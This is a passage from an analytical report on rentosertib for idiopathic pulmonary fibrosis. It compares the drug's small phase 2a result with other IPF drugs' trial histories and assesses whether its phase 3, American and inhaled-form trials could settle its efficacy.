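An earlier antibody, BG00011, blocked one of the same two proteins. In trials with up to 40 weeks of treatment, patients had more acute exacerbations on the antibody than on placebo. Some researchers suspected that blocking TGF-β for months could cause inflammation. Lancaster and colleagues thought the problem might be specific to BG00011, partly because they had seen no sign of it in their own 12-week trial. The results of BEACON-IPF make it much less likely that the problem was specific to BG00011.

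Like bexotegrast, rentosertib weakens the TGF-β signal, although by a different route. The small excess of acute exacerbations at 60 mg once daily could easily be due to chance, but the bexotegrast results are a reason to take it more seriously than its p-value alone would justify.

### Drugs whose benefit held up

Nintedanib's phase 2 trial, TOMORROW, was by far the largest in the table. It tested four doses against placebo for a year, with about 86 people in each arm. Patients on the highest dose lost 60 mL of FVC a year, compared with 190 mL on placebo. The p-value was 0.06 or 0.01, depending on how the statisticians corrected for testing several doses, so even this trial wasn't conclusive on its own.

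The two INPULSIS trials then confirmed the effect, with yearly benefits of 125.3 and 93.7 mL, compared with 130 mL in TOMORROW. Acute exacerbations were also much less common on nintedanib in TOMORROW, but only one of the INPULSIS trials found a significant delay in the first exacerbation. Early findings on exacerbations often don't hold up, because trials record few exacerbations and a difference of a few patients can look large.

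Nerandomilast is the best precedent for rentosertib, since its phase 2 trial also lasted only 12 weeks. FVC barely changed in patients on the drug, while those on placebo lost 82 mL if they took no antifibrotic and 59 mL if they did. The trial tested one dose, so nobody could pick the best of several. It randomised 147 people 2:1 to the drug or placebo, so about 98 took the dose that advanced to later trials, more than five times as many as took 60 mg of rentosertib once daily.

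In FIBRONEER-IPF, patients on 18 mg of nerandomilast lost 68.8 mL less lung capacity over a year than those on placebo, according to AJMC's *Nerandomilast Slows Lung Function Decline in Patients With IPF* (2025). The phase 2 trial had found a similar benefit, 62 to 88 mL, after only 12 weeks. If the benefit in FIBRONEER-IPF built up evenly over the year, it would have been only about 16 mL at week 12. The small trial identified a useful drug but probably exaggerated its early effect by a factor of four or five.

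Oldham and colleagues report that the gap in FVC kept growing, reaching 124.1 mL at week 76, with an interval from 75.7 to 172.6 mL. Part of the increase may reflect which patients were still in the trial, since only 650 of the 1,177 had a reading at that point. The week-76 analysis also handled deaths differently from the one-year analysis, which assigned low FVC values to patients who had died.

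The results for other outcomes were mixed. The key secondary endpoint was the time to a first acute exacerbation, hospital admission for a lung problem, or death. At least one of these events occurred in 23.7% of patients on 18 mg and 26.2% on placebo, with a hazard ratio of 0.99 and a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.31. Among patients on 18 mg, 6.6% died, compared with 9.2% on 9 mg and 10.7% on placebo. The lower death rate at 18 mg is encouraging but could be due to chance.

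The hazard ratio for death on 18 mg of nerandomilast was 0.26 (interval 0.07 to 0.91) among patients who took no antifibrotic, but 1.12 among those taking pirfenidone. Pirfenidone lowers the level of nerandomilast in the blood, so this could be a real interaction, but subgroup results can vary widely even in a trial this large. *Nerandomilast Benefits Hold in US Patients With IPF, Diarrhea Common* (McCrear, 2026) reports that American patients on 18 mg were 131.7 mL ahead of placebo at one year, nearly twice the overall figure, though there is no obvious reason for the drug to work better in Americans. Rentosertib's gain of 188 mL warrants much more caution because it comes from a far smaller subgroup.

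Inhaled treprostinil has also succeeded in phase 3, but it didn't first go through a small trial designed for IPF, so it isn't in the table. In TETON-2, one of its two phase 3 trials, the hazard ratio for clinical worsening was 0.71. *Inhaled Treprostinil Reduces Recurrent IPF Events, With Steven Nathan, MD* (Nathan, 2026) describes a later analysis that counted repeated events as well as first ones. There were 126 events on the drug and 161 on placebo.

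### Newer candidates

Admilparant blocks the receptor for LPA, the molecule that ziritaxestat was meant to reduce. BMS-986020, an earlier drug aimed at the same receptor, slowed the loss of FVC over 26 weeks, but its phase 2 trial ended early. According to the review *Beyond attenuation*, the drug raised liver enzymes and caused three cases of gallbladder inflammation.

Admilparant's phase 2 trial had a borderline result. Percent predicted FVC fell by 1.2 points on 60 mg and 2.7 points on placebo, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.1 to 3.0 points. On 30 mg it fell by 2.8 points, according to the abstract in DZL's *Science and Research*, so the lower dose showed no benefit over placebo.

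Bristol Myers Squibb announced phase 3 results in October 2026 in which only the lower dose significantly improved FVC. *Bristol Myers dips on 'confounding' lung drug results* (Gardner, 2026) quotes an analyst who said the higher dose's failure "requires further explanation". The company has not published the size of either effect, so chance, side effects and missing data are all possible explanations.

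Two weeks earlier, the company had confirmed a "limited number" of liver-related events, including one death, in its trials of admilparant, according to *Bristol Myers trial revisions shake confidence in new class of fibrosis drugs* (Gardner, 2026). It is unclear whether the drug caused them. The history of these two drugs is still relevant to rentosertib, because liver problems led seven patients to withdraw from GENESIS-IPF, and such problems can end a drug's development even if it slows scarring.

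One drug aimed at the LPA pathway failed, another slowed the decline but was too toxic, and a third has met its main goal in phase 3. So even if TNIK turns out to be a good target, rentosertib may not be the right drug for it.

Deupirfenidone is pirfenidone with some hydrogen atoms replaced by a heavier form, deuterium, so that the body breaks it down more slowly. In its 26-week trial, patients on the higher dose lost 21.5 mL of forced vital capacity, compared with 51.6 mL on ordinary pirfenidone and 112.5 mL on placebo. The difference between the two drugs, about 30 mL, is less than one standard error in a trial of this size. Deupirfenidone probably works, since pirfenidone does, but it may not work better than pirfenidone.

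Taladegib blocks Hedgehog, another signalling pathway that activates fibroblasts. In a 12-week trial of 41 people, percent predicted FVC rose by 1.9 points on the drug and fell by 1.3 points on placebo. *Four Major Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Advances From 2026* (McCrear, 2026) also describes a later analysis of CT scans that found improvements in lung volume. But bexotegrast also had encouraging scans at 12 weeks.

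### Why phase 2 results mislead

Luca Richeldi, a professor of respiratory disease in Rome who helped lead several of these trials, reviewed the failures of ziritaxestat, zinpentraxin alfa and pamrevlumab at a European conference in 2024. According to AJMC, he blamed small samples, short treatment, a few extreme readings, and antifibrotics that patients took in phase 3 but not in phase 2.

The first three explanations have good support. Ziritaxestat's first trial had only 23 patients, bexotegrast's was probably too short to reveal the harm, and two extreme readings misled the developers of zinpentraxin alfa. The argument about other antifibrotics is weaker as a general explanation, because most patients in bexotegrast's phase 2a trial were already taking an antifibrotic, as were most in FIBRONEER-IPF, which succeeded.

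Placebo patients also declined faster in the small trials than in the larger ones. In 12 weeks they lost 70 mL in the ziritaxestat trial, 110.5 mL in the bexotegrast trial and 59 to 82 mL in the nerandomilast trial. The larger trials imply a loss of about 35 to 40 mL over the same period. Lancaster and colleagues point out that placebo groups in other phase 2 trials lost 60 to 101 mL, so their own figure wasn't unusual. But a trial is more likely to look promising, and to attract notice, if its placebo patients happen to do badly. If bexotegrast's placebo arm had lost 40 mL, the advantage of the 320 mg dose would have been about 70 mL, half the published figure.

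Rentosertib's result depends on the average gain of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg once-daily arm, which is more than three times the largest gain in millilitres in the table. A bad placebo arm doesn't explain the result, since those patients lost only 20.3 mL. Either rentosertib does something that the other drugs don't, or the gain in the 60 mg once-daily arm was due to chance. Chance is the safer assumption because that arm had only about ten readings.

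Richeldi suggested trials that can adapt as data come in, stricter handling of outliers and missing readings, and more attention to survival and quality of life. These proposals are sensible, but only some would help a trial as small as GENESIS-IPF. Adaptive designs and better statistics can limit the effect of a few bad readings, but they can't make results from 18 patients as reliable as results from 200.

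### A rough base rate for rentosertib

Seven drugs in the table have had a later trial. Nintedanib, nerandomilast and admilparant slowed the loss of FVC in theirs, a success rate of 43%. With so few drugs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 10% to 82%. Three of the seven drugs had a phase 2 trial that lasted 12 weeks, and of those only nerandomilast succeeded in its later trial.

The selection could bias this rate in either direction. Famous failures attract more discussion than drugs that companies quietly drop, and two of the three successes had much larger phase 2 trials than rentosertib's. Novara and colleagues reviewed the drugs now in development and concluded that "translational success remains limited", but they didn't give a rate.

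About one in three is a reasonable starting estimate of rentosertib's chance of success in phase 3. Its phase 2a trial looks more like the failures than the successes, because the arms were small, the difference from placebo wasn't statistically significant, and a third of the patients on the best dose stopped early. The unusually large gain in FVC is a reason for only slight optimism. This estimate is far below the 87% calculated earlier with an invented prior, partly because the 87% was the chance of any benefit. That includes an FVC improvement of 10 mL a year, which would almost certainly be too small for the drug to succeed in phase 3.

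The successful drugs also suggest how large a real benefit might be. Nerandomilast, nintedanib and inhaled treprostinil beat placebo by roughly 70 to 125 mL after a year. If rentosertib works, an advantage in that range would be a very good result, even though it would seem less impressive than what GENESIS-IPF reported after 12 weeks.

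## Which trials could settle whether the drug works?

GENESIS-IPF-3, a phase 3 trial in China, is the only current trial of rentosertib large and long enough to give a fairly clear answer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had taken a dose. The company had earlier planned a global phase 2b trial instead. It also started a small trial in the United States.

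| | Phase 2b plan of 2024 | GENESIS-IPF-3 | US phase 2a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned patients | About 270 | 320 | 60, later 40 |
| Arms | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Length of treatment | More than 12 weeks | 52 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Location | Several countries | China | United States |
| Primary endpoint | Not announced | Annual rate of FVC decline | Adverse events |

### The phase 3 trial

Insilico Medicine's Chinese announcement, *英矽智能首款AI药物进入III期临床研究* (2026), gives the fullest description of the phase 3 design. In this double-blind trial, investigators will randomise patients at 47 centres across China to once-daily rentosertib tablets or placebo tablets. The secondary endpoints include time to first disease progression, gas transfer (DLCO) and quality of life. Xu Zuojun, who led the phase 2a trial, also leads this one.

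The company's July announcements don't give the dose in milligrams, the randomisation ratio, the rules on background therapy or the schedule of liver tests. The dose is probably 60 mg, because that was the once-daily dose with the good FVC result. The announcements also don't define "disease progression", which in other IPF trials has usually meant some combination of a large fall in FVC, an acute exacerbation, a hospital admission and death.

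On an earnings call in August, Insilico Medicine (2026) said it expected topline results by 2029. That is plausible. GENESIS-IPF took about 11 months to enrol 71 patients at 22 hospitals. At the same pace per centre, 47 centres would need about 23 months to enrol 320 patients, and the last patient would finish treatment around August 2029.

Statisticians typically calculate an annual rate of decline by fitting a straight line through each patient's FVC readings over the year and taking its slope. This uses every reading, so one bad test matters less than when comparing only the first and last visits, and patients who leave early still contribute data.

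The slope can mislead if the drug's effect isn't steady, though. If rentosertib added 100 mL by week 12 and then did nothing more, patients would go on to decline as fast as those on placebo. But with breathing tests at the start and at weeks 12, 24, 36 and 52, the fitted line would show a decline about 78 mL a year slower than on placebo. The trial would probably count as a success, even though the drug had stopped helping after three months. The averages at each visit would show this, so Insilico should publish them too.

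### How large a benefit could it detect?

Whether a trial could settle the question depends mostly on how much patients' yearly changes in forced vital capacity vary. A standard deviation of 300 mL is a reasonable assumption, and the confidence interval from ISABELA 2, one of the failed ziritaxestat trials, implies a slightly lower figure. In a trial with 160 patients per arm, the standard error of the difference between arms would be about 34 mL. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 94 mL a year, and any measured difference above about 66 mL would be statistically significant.

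ZEPHYRUS-1, the failed pamrevlumab trial, is a reason for caution. It had 356 patients, slightly more than GENESIS-IPF-3, but its confidence interval was wide enough to imply a standard deviation of about 600 mL. The table shows the chance of a significant result under both assumptions.

| True benefit over placebo in a year | Chance of detection, SD 300 mL | Chance of detection, SD 600 mL |
|---|---|---|
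| 50 mL | 32% | 11% |
| 69 mL, as for nerandomilast | 54% | 18% |
| 94 mL, as in the weaker nintedanib trial | 80% | 29% |
| 125 mL, as in the stronger nintedanib trial | 96% | 46% |
| 188 mL | Over 99% | 80% |

So if rentosertib is about as good as nerandomilast, GENESIS-IPF-3 has only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the benefit. The trial is well suited to a drug that adds about 100 mL and maintains that gain. If the measured difference were zero, the interval would run from about −66 to +66 mL, assuming an SD of 300 mL. That would rule out an effect as large as Insilico hopes for, but not a modest benefit.

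Early withdrawals would make a benefit harder to detect. If a third of those on the drug stopped early, as on 60 mg once daily in phase 2a, and got no benefit, the other two-thirds would need an average benefit of about 141 mL for the trial to keep its 80% chance of detecting a benefit. If patients kept stopping at the phase 2a rate, only about one in six would still be taking the drug at week 52. That estimate is too pessimistic if most side effects appear early, but the number of withdrawals may still matter as much as the number of patients enrolled.

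Other developers plan larger trials. Syfrah lists a target of 420 patients for a phase 3 trial of HSK44459, and Decentrialz's *A Adaptive Design Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Efficacy and Safety* lists 508 for a trial of TDI01 in China. FindATrial's *HEC585 tablets for people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF)* lists 472, but that trial divides patients among HEC585, pirfenidone and placebo. If the three groups are equal, each will have about 157 patients, almost the same group size as in GENESIS-IPF-3.

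### Which weaknesses of the first trial remain?

The new design handles multiple comparisons well because it has one drug arm and a primary outcome, FVC, chosen in advance.

Larger arms also make the trial less sensitive to chance. An error of 600 mL in one patient's reading would shift the average of 17 patients by 35 mL, but the average of 160 patients by less than 4 mL. The mix of patients in each arm should also be more alike. If half of all patients take an antifibrotic, the chance that the share taking one differs between the two arms by at least 20 percentage points is well below 1 in 1,000, compared with nearly one in four for the key comparison in phase 2a. Centres will average about seven patients each, up from about three. Differences between their spirometers will still add noise, and Insilico Medicine quotes Xu asking for "cross-center data consistency".

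A year of treatment can reveal many harms that 12 weeks would miss. Patients on bexotegrast, for example, took an average of 33 weeks to get worse. If none of 160 people taking rentosertib has a particular side effect, that side effect probably affects fewer than 1 in 53 patients. In phase 2a, the corresponding limit for 60 mg once daily was 1 in 6.

The trial is still too small to reveal much about survival. At the death rate in FIBRONEER-IPF, about 13 patients on placebo would die during the year. Exacerbations, hospital admissions and deaths together might affect 20% of patients, or 64 people across both arms. With that many events, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the drug halved the risk. Counting large falls in FVC as progression would add events and make an effect easier to detect, but the result would then overlap with the primary endpoint.

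Whether rentosertib helps people who already take an antifibrotic will probably remain uncertain. The trial can't test this if it excludes them. If they make up half of each arm, it could reliably detect a difference in the drug's benefit between them and the other patients only if that difference were about 190 mL a year. The question matters more now that Chinese patients can also take nerandomilast.

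Side effects could still reveal to some investigators which patients are taking the drug. Chen Chang, who helps lead the trial, has already spoken of rentosertib's "potential to control and even reverse" IPF, and investigators who share that hope could then influence the breathing tests. Keeping liver results from the staff who run spirometry would reduce this risk.

All 47 centres in the phase 3 trial are in China, according to Insilico Medicine's July announcement, although the company called the trial "global" in August (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The phase 2a trial had the same geographical limitation. A clear success would be good evidence that the drug works in people generally, since IPF is much the same disease everywhere, but regulators elsewhere would probably still want data on exposure, side effects and combinations with local treatments.

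### Why Insilico skipped phase 2b

In November 2024, Zhavoronkov told GEN that Insilico planned a "potentially pivotal" global phase 2b trial with 90 patients in each of three arms, though the numbers depended on talks with regulators. The trial could begin by the second half of 2025. By mid-2025 the plan had changed. Scrip's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that the company would go straight to phase 3 in China and run a combined phase 2b/3 trial in the United States.

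On the August 2026 call, Feng Ren said China's Center for Drug Evaluation had allowed the company to skip phase 2b "because of the remarkable efficacy". The centre had also named rentosertib a breakthrough therapy in May 2025, a status that can bring a developer more advice and a faster review. But permission to start a trial doesn't show that the drug works, and "remarkable" overstates a difference with a p-value of 0.16.

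There is a reasonable case for the change, because putting all the patients into a single comparison gives a better test of one dose. If the three arms of the earlier plan were two doses and a placebo, and treatment lasted a year, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 125 mL for each dose. The new trial has the same chance of detecting a smaller benefit, 94 mL.

Without a phase 2b trial, nobody will have compared the doses properly. Admilparant's phase 3 trial would have failed if its developer had tested only the higher of the two doses. GENESIS-IPF-3 tests only one dose, so if too many patients stop because of side effects, the investigators won't know whether a lower dose would have done better. A global phase 2b trial would also have included patients outside China much sooner.

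The American phase 2b/3 trial now looks unlikely to happen soon. A note in Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) says that the company put its US application to test the oral drug on "inactive status", citing "changes in our R&D strategies" without further explanation. A company can't run trials under an inactive application, but it can later ask to resume.

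### The American trial

The US phase 2a trial, NCT05975983, started in February 2024. An earlier version of its registry entry, available from Veeva, lists 60 participants and describes a study to evaluate safety and tolerability against placebo for up to 12 weeks. Zhavoronkov hoped that the Chinese results would speed up enrolment, but the target fell to 40. By November 2025 the entry described a "revised" study meant to "demonstrate safety", according to Syfrah. The primary endpoint is still the percentage of patients with a treatment-emergent adverse event.

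The 12 American sites include the universities where Tejaswini Kulkarni and Toby Maher work, two specialists whom Insilico quoted in its post about the Chinese results. The eligibility rules are nearly the same as those in GENESIS-IPF. Patients take tablets of the drug or a placebo once a day.

It is unclear whether the trial is still running. The registry gives a completion date of 28 February 2026, but a June copy of the entry, *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)*, still lists the trial as recruiting. Insilico had made its US application inactive by mid-August, so the trial has most likely stopped enrolling and the entry is out of date. FDAAA TrialsTracker, which monitors whether sponsors report results on time, showed no results for the trial in March 2026 (*NCT05975983*) and lists them as due by 28 February 2027.

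Even with all 40 patients, 20 in each arm, the trial could reliably detect only an FVC difference of about 180 mL or more after 12 weeks, if the standard deviation is 200 mL. A good result would therefore be mildly encouraging, and a bad one would be only weak evidence against the drug.

The trial could be most useful for measuring blood levels of the drug. If drug exposure varies between patients by 40% of the average, 20 Americans and 18 Chinese patients on the same dose would be enough to detect a difference in average exposure of about 35%. A difference that large could mean Americans need a different dose. The Chinese phase 2a patients took capsules, while phase 3 patients take tablets, so the American data could also help show how much drug the tablets deliver in people with IPF. Any liver problems would be informative too, especially in patients taking nintedanib. Insilico should publish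 these results even if it enrolled only a dozen people.

### The inhaled form

Insilico is also developing an inhaled solution of rentosertib, which China cleared for human testing in April 2026. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico’s Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026) describes a phase 1 trial of about 80 people. In the first part, healthy volunteers will take single and repeated doses of the drug or a placebo. In the second, people with IPF will take repeated doses, unblinded and without a placebo group. The trial can show whether people tolerate the solution and how much of the drug reaches the blood, but any rise in the patients' FVC would therefore be hard to interpret.

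The main attraction of inhaling the drug is lower exposure outside the lungs. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment in GENESIS-IPF, according to Drug Discovery and Development. A swallowed drug passes through the gut and liver before it reaches the lungs, while an inhaled drug reaches them directly. Insilico reports that exposure after inhalation is 50 times higher in the lungs than in the blood, presumably based on animal measurements. If a pill produced equal exposure in both, an inhaled dose with the same effect on the lungs would expose the rest of the body to a fiftieth as much drug.

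The benefit in patients could be much smaller. People swallow part of what they inhale, and less air reaches badly scarred parts of the lung, where the drug may be needed most. Drug levels in those areas could be low even if the average level in lung tissue is high. Insilico reports that the inhaled drug improved lung function and reduced scarring in rats, but the company used the bleomycin model, in which many failed IPF drugs have also worked.

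Other inhaled drugs have had mixed results in IPF. Treprostinil succeeded in two phase 3 trials, but GB-0139 did considerably worse than placebo on FVC over 52 weeks, as BioWorld reported in 2023. Inhaling rentosertib might solve a safety problem, but it won't help if blocking TNIK doesn't slow the disease. GENESIS-IPF-3 will first test whether it does. If the pill works but too many patients have to stop taking it, the inhaled form will become much more important.
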